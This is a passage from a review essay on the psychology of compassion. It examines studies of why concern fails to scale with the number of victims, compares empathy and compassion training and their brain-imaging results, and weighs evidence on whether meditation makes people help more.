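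A preregistered replication of Kogut and Ritov's design, with 1,835 Americans, had a similar result. Willingness to give, distress and concern were about the same for one sick child as for eight. The donations were hypothetical and could not exceed $5, and many participants chose the maximum, which may have hidden a difference in giving. But the $5 limit doesn't explain why ratings of distress and concern didn't differ either.

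The identifiable victim effect looks especially doubtful. A meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of only .05 between identification and helping, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) adjusted the pooled results for the fact that positive findings are more likely to be published, and the correlation fell to .002. They also failed to reproduce the Rokia result.

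*Helping one or helping many?* (2019) combines 95 samples totaling 13,259 people, and finds that larger groups of victims reduced both the intention to help and actual helping. They also reduced the pleasure people expected from helping and their belief that it would make a difference, but had no significant effect on concern. These results suggest that people may help a large group less without caring less about it.

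Outside the laboratory, donations can even rise with the number of victims. *Compassion for all* reports that crowdfunding projects raised more money when they seemed to benefit more people. Projects for large groups may also have more ambitious targets or better publicity, so this doesn't prove that donors gave more because there were more victims. But it is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to give less as the number of victims grows.

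A flat response fits the largest experiments best. That still needs explaining, because eight dying children are a much greater loss than one.

### Insensitivity to number or deliberate restraint

Slovic argues that concern weakens because feeling is insensitive to the number of victims. Feeling depends on attention and mental images, and people can picture one child more vividly than a crowd. They also see an individual as a coherent unit, but don't usually see a group that way. In support of this, Västfjäll and colleagues reversed the decline in concern by describing several children as a single unit.

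Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, argue instead that people regulate their feelings, stopping themselves from feeling much because they expect the needs of a large group to be overwhelming or expensive to meet. Cameron and Payne found 22 earlier demonstrations of the collapse, 15 of which had asked participants for a donation. As in the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, the request may have given people a reason to avoid being moved.

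If concern weakens with more victims because people regulate their feelings, it should not weaken when they have no reason to restrain those feelings or little ability to do so. If it weakens because feeling is insensitive to number, it should still weaken in both cases.

Before running three experiments, Cameron and Payne checked that large groups seem expensive to help. On a seven-point scale, 61 students rated the cost of helping eight children in Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan, at 4.47, compared with 3.31 for one child.

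**Expecting a request.** In the first experiment, 120 students saw the photograph, name and age of one child from Darfur or of each of eight children. Half expected to be asked later how much they would donate. All rated their compassion on nine items, including how sympathetic and warm they felt. Students who expected no request felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected a request felt slightly less for eight, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .28). The clearer result is that expecting a request reduced compassion for eight children (p = .01) but not for one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that expecting a request stops compassion from rising with the number of victims than that it makes compassion fall. The students' sense of distance from the children, their sense of responsibility, and their belief that they could make a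 difference did not follow the same pattern.

In Cameron and Payne's second experiment, 60 students saw one, four or eight children, and all expected to be asked for money. They moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt, then filled in a questionnaire about their difficulties in managing emotions. Students with few difficulties were less upset when there were more children, but the number of children made no reliable difference to students with many difficulties. The gap between the two groups became significant only after 30 seconds. Feelings about the larger groups of children did not rise and then fall, so Cameron and Payne conclude that students who were good at managing their emotions prevented the emotion from developing.

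Skilled regulators were somewhat more upset overall than poor ones (p = .06), so instead of suppressing anything, these students may have let themselves feel more for one child because they knew they could handle the emotion. That would fit Eisenberg's finding that intense emotion goes with sympathy in children who regulate it well.

**Instructions to feel or not to feel.** In the third experiment, Cameron and Payne told some of 112 students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. Students told to stay detached became more upset over the minute about one child, but not about eight. Students told to let themselves feel became more upset in both cases. Their feelings may also have been weaker for eight children than for one, but the difference was not reliable (p = .10). The instruction to stay detached did not by itself significantly reduce feeling for eight children,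 although Cameron and Payne's explanation depends most on that effect.

In the last two experiments, students rated how "upset" they felt for the children. These ratings could reflect distress or concern, so only the first experiment is clearly relevant to compassion.

Together, the experiments suggest that restraint can make people's emotional response weaken as the number of victims grows, when it would otherwise stay the same. They do less to explain why the response doesn't grow with the number of victims. If restraint were the only reason, the students who let themselves feel should have been more upset about eight children than about one, and they were not. The expense of helping can't explain Kogut and Ritov's original result either, since treating eight children cost the same in total as treating one, although people could still have feared being overwhelmed. Probably both explanations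 are partly right.

### When feeling falls but the wish to help does not

Cameron and Payne's compassion scale mixes items about how sympathetic or touched people feel with items about whether giving money is appropriate and how important it is that the children not suffer. Researchers at the University at Buffalo separated the two kinds of items in two experiments, with 236 and 155 students, again asking about the children from Darfur.

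In the first experiment, students who were good at regulating their emotions felt less concern for eight children than for one, but only when the researchers gave no instructions about whose feelings to think about. Students asked to imagine the children's feelings or to think about their own felt more concern when there were more children. The wish to help also rose with the number of children, regardless of the instructions or how well the students regulated their emotions.

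In the second experiment, the wish to help was weaker when there were eight children, but only among students who had just written about a value that mattered to them. The researchers suggest that affirming a value makes people feel secure enough to give up on a goal that looks hard to reach. A programming error left only 101 students in this analysis, so the experiment needs repeating.

Students with a stronger wish to help, one part of compassion, pledged more money. Students with more concern, the other part, tended to be more distressed but did not pledge more once the researchers had adjusted for the wish to help.

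This doesn't show that concern is useless, because Batson claims that concern leads people to help by making them want to help, and adjusting for that wish removes the effect concern should have through it. An item about whether it is appropriate to give money is also bound to predict who gives it. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a person can feel less for many victims than for one and still want to help them more.

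### Bloom's case for reasoned compassion

In *Against Empathy* (2016), Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight. A person can share the fear of one child in a hospital bed but not the separate fears of a thousand children. People also share feelings more easily with those who are nearby, attractive or similar to them. Someone guided by shared feeling will therefore help the people whose feelings they share, even if the same money would relieve more suffering elsewhere. Bloom recommends compassion guided by reasoning: caring that people suffer and then working out how to help the most.

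One of Bloom's examples is a 1995 experiment by Batson's group. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could move her up a waiting list ahead of children in greater need. They were much more likely to do so if the researchers had asked them to imagine how she felt. This is good evidence that feeling for one person can lead to unfairness. But the feeling Batson measured was concern, which Bloom thinks is a better guide than empathy.

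If shared affect is criticized for not responding to the number of victims, studies of group size suggest that the same criticism applies to concern. When Cameron and Payne's students expected to be asked for help, their warmth and sympathy did not increase with the number of children. In the large replication, neither concern nor distress changed with the number of victims.

Bloom can answer that this is why compassion needs reasoning. A donor who cares about children can look up which charity saves the most of them, without having to feel eight times as much concern for eight children as for one. This is a sensible way to choose a charity, but the reasoning corrects the error, and a donor who shares one child's fear could consult the same figures. None of these experiments compared people who reason from concern with people who reason from shared affect, as researchers would need to do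 to show that concern is the better starting point.

Defenders of empathy also doubt that its limits are fixed. Cameron argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2015) that if numbness to large groups is a choice, people can learn to choose differently. He acknowledged that people seem to care about many victims mainly when they don't have to act. The Buffalo experiment gives him some support, because thinking about feelings made concern rise with the number of victims instead of confining it to one child. Marsh's kidney donors also pose a problem for Bloom, because studies of such donors have found both unusually strong sharing of a stranger's pain and a commitment to helping impartially.

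Reasoning can also reduce generosity. When Small and colleagues taught people about the bias towards identifiable victims, those people gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell. This result needs caution too, because Maier failed to reproduce the main effect. But in later experiments on charity, deliberation again lowered overall willingness to help without making people significantly more generous to a group than to one person. These participants were deciding whether to give at all. Bloom's advice may work better for people who have already decided to give and only need to choose where.

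## What compassion training changes in feeling and in the brain

When Bloom advises people to rely on compassion, he assumes that they can learn to feel it where they would otherwise feel distressed. Singer assumes the same when she recommends compassion training for health workers at risk of burnout. Researchers have tested this assumption by training volunteers for between a week and nine months and comparing how they respond to films or pictures of suffering before and after the training.

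### What trainees practise

*A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* (Zeng, Chio and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two exercises from Buddhism. In loving-kindness meditation, people wish for someone to be happy. In compassion meditation, they think of someone who is suffering and wish for the suffering to end. Courses in "compassion training" may use either or both.

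*Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a course that consisted mainly of loving-kindness meditation. Trainees sat upright or walked in silence and pictured someone they loved, such as a child, until they felt warmth. They then tried to feel the same warmth towards themselves, a close friend or relative, someone they felt neutral about, a person in difficulty, and finally strangers and people in general. According to *The Compassionate Brain* (Klimecki and Singer, 2017), trainees also cultivated wishes such as "May you be happy" for each person. A guided exercise lasted 15 to 30 minutes.

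The course in Weng, Lapate and colleagues' *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training* (2018) dealt more directly with suffering. Trainees recalled or imagined a time when someone had suffered, observed their own thoughts and bodily reactions without judging them, and then wished the person relief. They paid attention to sensations around the heart and pictured a golden light reaching from their heart to the other person's. They did this for a loved one, themselves, a stranger and someone they were in conflict with. Observing their own reactions is relevant to Batson's account of distress because it gives people practice in noticing their discomfort and then turning their attention back to the sufferer.

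In empathy training, people also imagine a series of others, but they try to feel each person's suffering as if it were their own. Klimecki and Singer report that trainees used sentences such as "I share your pain". The exercise encourages them to ignore the self-other distinction, so it may train something closer to empathic distress than to empathy as Singer defines it. Feeling worse afterwards therefore wouldn't show that ordinary shared affect is harmful.

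### Scans of expert meditators

Brain imaging of compassion training began with people who had meditated for years. In a 2008 study by Lutz and colleagues, expert meditators and novices heard sounds that included a distressed woman, a laughing baby and a busy restaurant. The Center for Healthy Minds' *Study Shows Compassion Meditation Changes the Brain* reports that the experts' insula responded strongly to the emotional voices during compassion meditation, and more strongly when they described the meditation as more intense. The middle part of the insula was more active in experts than in novices. But the experts may have differed from the novices before they began meditating, since people who choose to practise compassion for years are unlikely to be typical.

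Singer's group scanned Matthieu Ricard, the Buddhist monk who described the two mothers at a child's bedside. He had practised daily for more than 35 years. In 15 scanning sessions over three days, he generated three kinds of compassion at different strengths. Strong compassion produced more activity than weak compassion in the striatum and medial orbitofrontal cortex, which respond to reward. Singer recounts that Ricard also thought about neglected children in an orphanage he had seen in a documentary the day before. When he tried only to share their pain, his anterior insula and midcingulate cortex became active and he felt very distressed. When he switched to compassion, he felt love and concern.

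These scans gave the researchers a hypothesis but are poor evidence for it. Ricard was a single participant with firm views about the difference between empathy and compassion, and he later became a co-author of the study that tested the hypothesis on beginners.

### A week of training in warmth

For the 2013 study, Klimecki and colleagues scanned 94 women aged 18 to 35 during the film task that Engen and Singer later gave to expert meditators. The women watched 12 silent clips of people in distress and 12 of everyday life, and after each clip rated their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings from 0 to 10. Then 28 women completed the compassion course and 30 completed a memory course, in which they learned word lists by picturing each item at a place along a route through Zurich. The remaining women only helped to validate the film task.

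Each course began with a six-hour day, followed by evening classes and practice at home. The compassion trainees reported an average of 5.7 hours of practice outside that day. Both groups then watched a new set of clips in the scanner.

After training, the compassion group reported more positive feeling than before in response to films of both suffering and everyday scenes. They scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the memory group. Klimecki and colleagues had also expected negative feeling to fall, but it didn't change reliably in either group.

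When watching others suffer, compassion trainees showed a larger rise in brain activity than the memory group. The difference appeared in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the putamen and pallidum (both deep in the brain and involved in reward and movement), and a midbrain area that includes the ventral tegmental area. The researchers looked for changes in regions that had responded to compassion in earlier experiments with 46 beginners, which makes a chance finding less likely. Several of these regions also belong to the rodent parenting circuit, though activity in them isn't specific to care.

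Before the second scan, the researchers encouraged participants to use what they had learned. Nearly all the compassion trainees who answered a questionnaire afterwards said they had. The scans therefore show how people can respond when prompted to meditate, which may differ from how they would react unprompted to an injured stranger. The prompt also treated the groups unequally, because the memory group had learned a method for memorising word lists, which is of little use when watching someone cry.

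After a week of practising kindness, trainees may also have taken "empathy" to mean warmth. Before the course, women who reported more empathy also reported more negative feeling (a correlation of .69). Afterwards the correlation was only .15 among the trainees, while in the memory group it remained high. This could mean that the trainees had learned to respond to others without becoming upset, but their empathy ratings had risen mainly for everyday scenes, where there was little to be upset about.

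Since positive feeling also rose for everyday scenes, the course may simply have put people in a better mood. In a randomized trial summarised by Zeng and colleagues, Barbara Fredrickson's group assigned 139 working adults to seven weeks of loving-kindness meditation or to a waiting list. Meditation increased positive emotions in daily life and had no significant effect on negative ones, the same pattern as in the film study. But ratings of compassion didn't rise significantly, so loving-kindness meditation can make people happier without making them noticeably more compassionate.

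### Empathy training followed by compassion training

The second study, Klimecki and colleagues' *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), compared the two kinds of training in the same people. Twenty-five women spent about a week on empathy training and then about a week on compassion training, which this time included wishing suffering people well. Another 28 women spent both weeks on memory training. Each new course began with a six-hour day. All the women watched the films in the scanner at the start, after the first week and after the second.

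| | After empathy training | After compassion training |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feeling | Rose | Returned to its original level |
| Positive feeling | No increase reported | Rose |
| Regions with increased activity | Anterior insula, anterior midcingulate cortex | Ventral striatum, pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, medial orbitofrontal cortex |

Empathy training increased activity in the core regions for shared pain, while compassion training increased activity in regions linked to reward. The researchers describe the two networks as non-overlapping and conclude that compassion can help people overcome empathic distress.

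This is the most direct evidence that people can learn to respond to the same kind of film in two different ways, but it is weaker evidence for two separate brain systems. A map of increased activity shows only the regions where the increase was large enough to pass a statistical threshold, so smaller increases don't appear. The anterior insula may have remained active during compassion without becoming more active than before. That would fit the meta-analysis of compassion studies, in which it was one of the most consistently active regions.

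Both kinds of training also affected how the women felt about everyday scenes. After empathy training, they felt worse even when they watched people walking or talking. Klimecki and Singer take this as a sign that sharing others' suffering too much makes normal situations seem more negative. Another explanation may be that a week of imagining other people's pain lowered the women's mood. After compassion training, they felt better about the everyday scenes too.

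### What the order of training leaves open

Compassion training always came after the empathy exercise, so negative feeling may have fallen because the women had stopped trying to feel other people's suffering as their own. Their mood might have recovered even if they had spent the second week learning word lists or doing nothing. Comparison with the memory group can't rule this out, because those women had never done the empathy exercise and so had no effects of it to recover from.

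The 2013 study makes this explanation more plausible. Women who took the compassion course without prior empathy training felt no less negative afterwards. If a week of compassion training reduces negative feeling only when empathy training has just raised it, much of the reduction may come from ending the empathy training. The evidence for an increase in positive feeling is stronger, because the increase appeared in both studies, with and without empathy training first.

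Two more groups would have helped to separate these possibilities:

| First week | Second week | In the 2014 study? | What the group can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory | Yes | Whether feelings change with time and repeated viewing |
| Empathy | Compassion | Yes | Whether people feel better after switching to compassion |
| Empathy | Memory | No | Whether they recover once they stop the empathy exercise |
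| Compassion | Empathy | No | Whether compassion has the same effects when it comes first |

In a crossover study, half the participants would receive empathy training first and the other half would receive compassion training first. If compassion training raised positive feeling in both orders, practice at watching the films or relief at finishing the empathy week could not fully explain the increase. A crossover would also show whether learning compassion first protects people from the effects of empathy training. But people can't unlearn compassion in a week, so those who learned it first might keep using it during empathy training. The comparison at the end of the first week would therefore be the easiest to interpret.

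Another problem is that the women may not have been assigned to groups at random. Zeng and colleagues class both studies as non-randomized. In the 2014 study, the empathy and compassion group was on average three years older than the memory group (25.9 versus 22.9). Random assignment would produce an age gap at least that large only about one time in 80. That gap probably has little effect on how people react to a film, but the groups may also have differed in something more important, such as how much they wanted to learn meditation.

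Expectation could also have affected the results. People who have spent a week learning to feel warmth can easily guess why they are being asked about positive feelings. Brain activity is harder to change deliberately, but expectation can still affect it. In Ashar's later trial, *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, placebo effects partly explained the increased response in the medial orbitofrontal cortex.

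If practice itself caused the changes, people who practised more might be expected to change more. Neither of Klimecki's studies found this, and Zeng and colleagues found few such associations in the 22 reports they reviewed. Only five of those reports found significant results for more than half of the associations they tested. This is only a weak reason to doubt that practice caused the changes, because most of the studies were small and relied on people's own records of their practice. Someone who finds compassion difficult may also practise more for that reason.

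Both of Klimecki's studies included only women, most of them in their twenties. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, but it leaves open whether men or older people would respond the same way.

In small randomized trials, a longer course has produced little change in the brain. Zeng and colleagues describe one in which 13 adults took an eight-week compassion course and 8 attended classes about health. Training had no detectable effect on brain activity or on how people felt when they watched others in pain. With so few participants, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. People whose anterior insula responded more strongly to others' pain later practised compassion meditation more. If this result holds in larger samples, sharing others' pain may help motivate people to learn compassion.

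### Looking at suffering

If compassion training helps people tolerate suffering, they should be able to look at suffering without becoming as upset. Weng and colleagues examined this by tracking people's eyes in a brain scanner.

The researchers randomly assigned men and women to two weeks of compassion training or reappraisal training, with 30 minutes of guided practice a day, and 56 completed the study. Reappraisal trainees practised reinterpreting stressful events in their own lives, for example by imagining that a year had passed and things had turned out well. In the scanner, participants saw pictures of people in distress or in ordinary situations. Compassion trainees silently wished the people well, while reappraisal trainees told themselves, for example, that the picture was a scene from a movie and nobody was really hurt. The researchers measured how much of the time each participant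 looked at the emotionally meaningful parts of each picture, such as faces and wounds.

Compassion trainees who came to look more at suffering, relative to ordinary scenes, tended to show a drop in amygdala activity. The reappraisal group showed no such relationship, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. In a region spanning the right anterior insula and part of the orbitofrontal cortex, more looking also went with less activity in the compassion group, but with more activity in the reappraisal group. The amygdala helps to produce bodily arousal, so these results fit the idea that compassion lets people face suffering more calmly.

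But training did not reliably change how much the compassion group preferred to look at suffering. Across both scans, its members spent 54.2% of the time looking at the emotional parts of distressing pictures, compared with 50.7% for the corresponding parts of ordinary ones. Participants had received brief instructions in their technique before the first scan, so the instruction to feel compassion may have been enough to produce this preference. The reappraisal group spent nearly as much time on the emotional parts of distressing pictures (53.3%), so it was not avoiding them.

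Usable eye-tracking data came from only 24 people, 12 in each group, and the relationship in the compassion group just reached significance (p = .05). Weng and colleagues call the findings preliminary. It is also unclear whether feeling calmer let some trainees look longer or looking longer made the pictures less alarming.

Compassion training doesn't always lower amygdala activity, either. In another small trial, after eight weeks of compassion training, participants tended to show a stronger right amygdala response to distressing pictures they viewed while not meditating. Those with larger increases also became less depressed. The amygdala responds to things that matter to a person as well as to threats, so a compassionate person might have more activity there because they care about the sufferer, or less because they are not afraid.

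### Three months of each practice

The ReSource project, which Singer led, is much larger than these studies. It enrolled 332 people aged 18 to 55, mostly from Germany, who had not meditated before. Training came in modules of three months, each with a three-day retreat, a weekly two-hour class and daily practice with an app:

- Presence trained attention and awareness of the body.
- Affect trained gratitude, loving-kindness and compassion, and taught people to tell compassion from empathy.
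- Perspective trained people to observe their own thoughts and understand those of others.

Two main groups began with Presence, then took the other two modules in opposite orders. A third group took only Affect, and a fourth had no training but took the same tests. Unlike Klimecki's 2014 study, the project varied the order of training. But it compared compassion training with training in understanding other people's thoughts, and had no module in which people only practised sharing pain.

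In the brain-imaging study that Favre, Kanske and colleagues (2021) report in *Decreased emotional reactivity*, participants saw pictures of human suffering before and after each module. Only the Affect module significantly reduced their negative feelings about the pictures. According to a UVA School of Medicine summary (2022), this reduction was associated with changes in brain network activity.

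This is stronger evidence that compassion training can reduce negative feeling than the 2014 study gave, because no empathy exercise had first made participants feel worse. The result also differs from the 2013 one, perhaps because three months of daily practice can achieve what a week can't. That would fit Engen and Singer's finding that very experienced meditators felt less negative emotion when they used compassion. The tasks differed too, since one study used short films and the other used pictures that participants had been led to anticipate. Affect also included several exercises besides compassion meditation, among them a daily conversation with a partner, so having someone to talk to may have contributed to the reduction.

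Changes in brain structure also depended on the practice. Singer reports that grey matter changed in prefrontal areas related to attention after Presence, in parietal and fronto-insular areas after Affect, and in the inferior frontal cortex and temporoparietal junction after Perspective. These changes correlated with improvements in the practised skills. IMPRS NeuroCom's *Improving social skills through mental training changes brain structure* (2017) adds that after three months of attention training, people improved on computer tests of attention but not significantly on measures of compassion or perspective-taking.

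The location of the changes after Affect fits poorly with the idea that compassion and empathy use separate networks. Singer describes the fronto-insular areas as crucial for both. If compassion training worked only by strengthening a separate affiliative system, the clearest changes should be in the striatum or medial orbitofrontal cortex. But Affect taught people about empathy as well as compassion, and a change in grey matter does not show how a region's function has changed.

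The project's finding that different practices have different effects has not held for every outcome. People released less of the stress hormone cortisol in a stressful social situation after either Affect or Perspective. Learning to understand others' thoughts may therefore help people with stress about as much as learning compassion does. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reported a later trial with an app, in which compassion scores rose whether people practiced mindfulness or did emotional exercises with a partner. The increases in compassion for others were small, between 0.24 and 0.35 standard deviations.

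### Removing distress, offsetting it or making it bearable

Compassion training could help a distressed person in three ways. It could weaken the bad feeling, add a warm feeling that offsets it, or leave the bad feeling just as strong but make the person less eager to escape it.

The evidence suggests that about a week of compassion training offsets negative feeling by adding positive feeling. In both of Klimecki's studies, positive feeling rose, but negative feeling never fell below its starting level. The seven-week trial of loving-kindness meditation had the same result in daily life. After months or years of practice, people also seem to feel less bad, although the evidence for this comes mainly from one large project and one small study of experts. No study has found that training eliminates negative feeling entirely.

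There is little evidence that compassion makes distress more bearable. Klimecki and Singer suggest that trainees kept their negative feelings because a compassionate person stays engaged with suffering instead of turning away. But nobody in their film studies had a chance to turn away, and Weng's eye-tracking results are too uncertain to supply the missing evidence.

Ratings of negative feeling could also miss the most important change, from being upset for oneself to being upset for the other person. A woman might feel bad before training because she can't stand to watch someone cry, and give the same rating afterward because she feels sorry for the person. To detect this change, researchers would need to ask trainees whom they were upset for and let them stop the film whenever they liked. If compassion makes distress bearable, trained people should stop fewer films than untrained people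 who feel equally bad.

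## Whether compassion training makes people help more

The film and picture studies measured how trainees felt about people they could not help. In other experiments, researchers gave trainees a chance to help and recorded what they did.

### A maze, a mean player and a pair of crutches

In *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) designed a computer game that did not seem to be about helping. Participants steered a character through a maze to a treasure worth half a Swiss franc, while another player, really a computer program, headed for a different treasure. Gates fell across both paths. When the other player ran out of keys, participants could open the gate with one of their own. Sometimes helping took only time, and sometimes there was a 25% chance that they would need the key later.

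The researchers compared 27 women who took a one-day course in loving-kindness meditation with 32 who learned a memory technique. Two to five days later, the meditators helped more often than before, while the memory group did not. The two groups' changes differed by about half a standard deviation. The evidence is weak because the meditators' own increase was significant only in a one-sided test (p = .04), and the women joined whichever course fitted their timetable. Meditation made no difference in the dictator game, where a participant divides money with a stranger who has none.

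In *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering*, Weng, Fox and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned people to the two-week compassion or reappraisal courses used in the eye-tracking study. Afterwards, each participant watched a player with $10 give only $1 to a player who had nothing. The participant had $5 and could spend any part of it to make the first player give the second twice that amount. Compassion trainees spent an average of $1.14 and reappraisal trainees $0.62, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.65).

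Compassion trainees also spent more than a separate group with no training, which suggests they did not outspend the reappraisal trainees only because reappraisal made people less generous. More worryingly, the researchers dropped 15 of the 56 people who finished because those people doubted that the other players were real. If compassion training makes people more trusting, dropping the doubters could have left different kinds of people in the two groups. The researchers also did not measure anyone's generosity before training.

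The game also combines helping a victim with taking money from someone who was unfair. *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* tested the two separately and found that compassion training increased helping but not punishment. The average amounts spent on helping, $1.14 and $0.61, are very close to the earlier ones, so the samples may overlap and this may not be an independent replication.

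Paul Condon and his colleagues staged a more lifelike test in 2013. Each participant took the last free chair of three in a waiting area. A woman then arrived on crutches, wincing, and leaned against the wall, while the actors in the other two chairs ignored her. Of the 20 people who had taken an eight-week meditation course, 10 offered her their seat within two minutes, compared with 3 of the 19 on a waiting list. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 25, by Fisher's exact test. But 26 of the 67 people recruited had dropped out, and those who finish a meditation course may be unusually conscientious.

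Some of Condon's meditators had practised compassion and others mindfulness, which means paying attention to present experience without judging it. The results were similar, with 6 of 11 people in the compassion group and 4 of 9 in the mindfulness group giving up their seats. *Mindfulness and Compassion* (Lim, Condon and DeSteno, 2015) then tested mindfulness alone, using an app that never mentioned kindness or compassion. After three weeks, 10 of 27 meditators (37%) gave up their seats, compared with 4 of 29 people (14%) who had played brain-training games. If meditation and the games had the same effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 15.

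Lim's experiment addresses two weaknesses of Condon's by giving the control group something to do and involving no inspiring teacher. But if the result is right, people can become more helpful without practising compassion. Lim and colleagues suggest that mindfulness may make people more attentive to their surroundings. Someone who notices the crutches sooner may offer a seat without caring any more about the person using them.

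### Three practices compared

The ReSource project is the best test of whether the content of the training matters. In *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) gave the project's participants a battery of tasks before training and towards the end of each module, then combined the results into three scores. The altruism score covered gifts to strangers, real donations to charity, helping in Leiberg's maze and some hypothetical choices. The second score measured how much people paid to punish unfair players, and the third came from questionnaires in which participants rated how kind and helpful they were.

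The table shows how much more each score rose after a module than among people with no training, in standard deviations.

| | Presence (attention) | Affect (compassion and gratitude) | Perspective (understanding thoughts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic behaviour | No reliable difference | 0.30 | No reliable difference |
| Paying to punish unfairness | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
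| Self-described kindness | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Only the module that included compassion reliably increased altruistic behaviour. The effect was small and did not depend on which module people had taken before. All three modules led people to describe themselves as kinder, but changes in self-description were virtually uncorrelated with changes in behaviour (r = −.02), so questionnaires are a poor guide to whether training makes people help.

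These results compare training with no training, so they don't directly show that the Affect module works better than Presence or Perspective. One of the two groups that took all three modules showed no reliable increase in altruism over the nine months. The altruism score also includes the dictator game, and when Leiberg and colleagues' own training didn't affect results in that game, they interpreted it as measuring fairness more than kindness.

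The lack of an effect after Presence seems to conflict with Lim's result, since both courses trained attention. Attention may matter more in a waiting room, where people can overlook someone's need, than in a task where they are asked directly how much to donate. The seat experiments were also small, so their results could be partly due to chance.

### A trial with a placebo for compassion

Trainees' expectations could affect how much they help as well as the feelings they report, and so could spending more time than usual thinking about people who suffer. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues designed a randomized trial to separate these influences from the effects of the meditation itself. *Effects of Compassion Meditation on a Psychological Model of Charitable Donation* (2016) reported on feelings and donations, and *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*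 added the brain scans.

The 57 participants had never practised compassion meditation, were at least moderately interested in meditation, and were willing to give some of their earnings to charity. Every day for four weeks, an app played each of them a short true story about someone who was suffering, such as an orphan or a homeless veteran. What else they did depended on their group:

- **Meditation (21 people).** They meditated for about 20 minutes a day, wishing peace to themselves, a loved one and the person in the story. The course also taught them to stay steady in the face of suffering, with the motto "soft front, strong back".
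- **Placebo (18 people).** They inhaled a nasal spray of salt water. The researchers told them it was oxytocin and gave them information about its power to increase compassion.
- **Familiarity (18 people).** They only listened to the story.

If meditators become more generous than the familiarity group, hearing about the same sufferers every day can't explain the difference. If they also become more generous than the placebo group, it is harder to attribute the difference to expecting to become compassionate or wanting to please the researchers. All but one person in the placebo group believed they had taken oxytocin, and the group had expected about as much benefit as the meditators did. But the control tasks took only about two minutes a day, compared with 20 for meditation, so the trial can't separate the effects of compassion from those of sitting quietly and relaxing.

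Before and after the four weeks, participants lay in a scanner and heard 24 stories, then decided how much to donate, up to $100, to a charity helping the person in each story. The next table gives the change within each group in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. The score for feelings combines tenderness, distress, blame, similarity to the sufferer and how much the sufferer would benefit from help.

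| Group | Change in feelings | Change in donations |
|---|---|---|
| Meditation | 0.61 (0.27 to 1.03) | 0.19 (−0.27 to 0.60) |
| Placebo | −0.03 (−0.56 to 0.41) | −0.27 (−0.58 to 0.22) |
| Familiarity | −0.53 (−0.95 to −0.18) | −0.67 (−1.06 to −0.36) |

The change in donations was $8.17 higher for meditators than for the familiarity group, mainly because the familiarity group gave less than before. Meditators did not reliably give more than they had at the start. Their advantage over the placebo group was $5.95, with an interval from −$2.33 to $14.23, so it could be due to chance. Meditators did reliably better than both groups on feelings.

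The researchers suggested that repeated exposure had desensitized the familiarity group, and Ashar hoped that meditation could help nurses and aid workers avoid burnout (CU Boulder, 2016). Training would then be valuable even if it only kept people as generous as they were. But every group heard a story each day, so the trial can't show that the stories caused the decline, and people may simply give less the second time someone asks.

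The brain results followed a similar pattern. When listening to reminders of the stories without meditating, meditators showed a clearly larger orbitofrontal response than the familiarity group, but the difference from the placebo group appeared only at a more lenient statistical threshold. Meditators whose response rose more also reported a larger change in feelings (r = .50), but the link with donations was weaker and not significant (r = .28). The team's brain markers of care and distress both tended to rise with meditation, though not reliably, so there is no sign here that training replaced distress with care.

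The trial was too small to settle the comparison with placebo. The researchers estimate that they would need 45 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a brain effect of the size they saw.

### Pooling the trials

Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 randomized studies and could pool results from 16. They found a moderate overall effect (r = .26). Compassion and empathy increased, but there was no reliable effect on aggression, prejudice or feeling connected to others. They rated most of the studies as weak in quality and none as strong.

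Their figures don't support the sharp contrast in their best-known conclusion, that compassion increased only in studies with a passive control group, such as a waiting list. The average effect was .36 with passive controls and .37 with active ones, though the estimate for active controls was less precise, with an interval from −.04 to .78. The finding about teachers deserves somewhat more attention. The effect was .42 when one of a study's authors taught the course and .26 when someone else or a recording did, but this difference wasn't reliable either. An author who teaches may be more inspiring, or may make it more obvious what participants are expected to say.

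The larger problem is that many of the compassion studies asked people how kind they were to themselves, rather than whether they helped others. In the studies that observed behaviour, the effect on compassion was .27, with an interval from .05 to .49. Kreplin and colleagues finished their search in May 2015, so they could not include the ReSource results or the placebo trial.

More recent reviews interpret the behavioural studies differently. *Spreading positive change* is optimistic and cites experiments in which people became more helpful after meditating once for a few minutes. If so little practice is enough, some of the benefit may come from having kindness in mind at the time, without any lasting change. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* raises the possibility that meditation makes people care less about money rather than more about others. That could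 explain larger donations and more spending in economic games, but not why people gave up their seats.

### Less distress, more warmth or something else

Training could make people help more by reducing their distress, by increasing their warmth, or in some other way. In Leiberg's study, both courses improved women's mood but only the meditators helped more, so a better mood alone was not enough to increase helping. The meditators' negative mood also fell, but this was a measure of their general mood, not of distress at someone's suffering.

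Weng and colleagues had participants rate, before and after training, how arousing they found pictures of suffering. Compassion trainees whose ratings fell more tended to give more money (r = −.45), while reappraisal trainees showed no such link (r = .09). This suggests that becoming calmer helped compassion trainees give more, but with about 20 people in each group, the two correlations do not differ reliably (p = .09).

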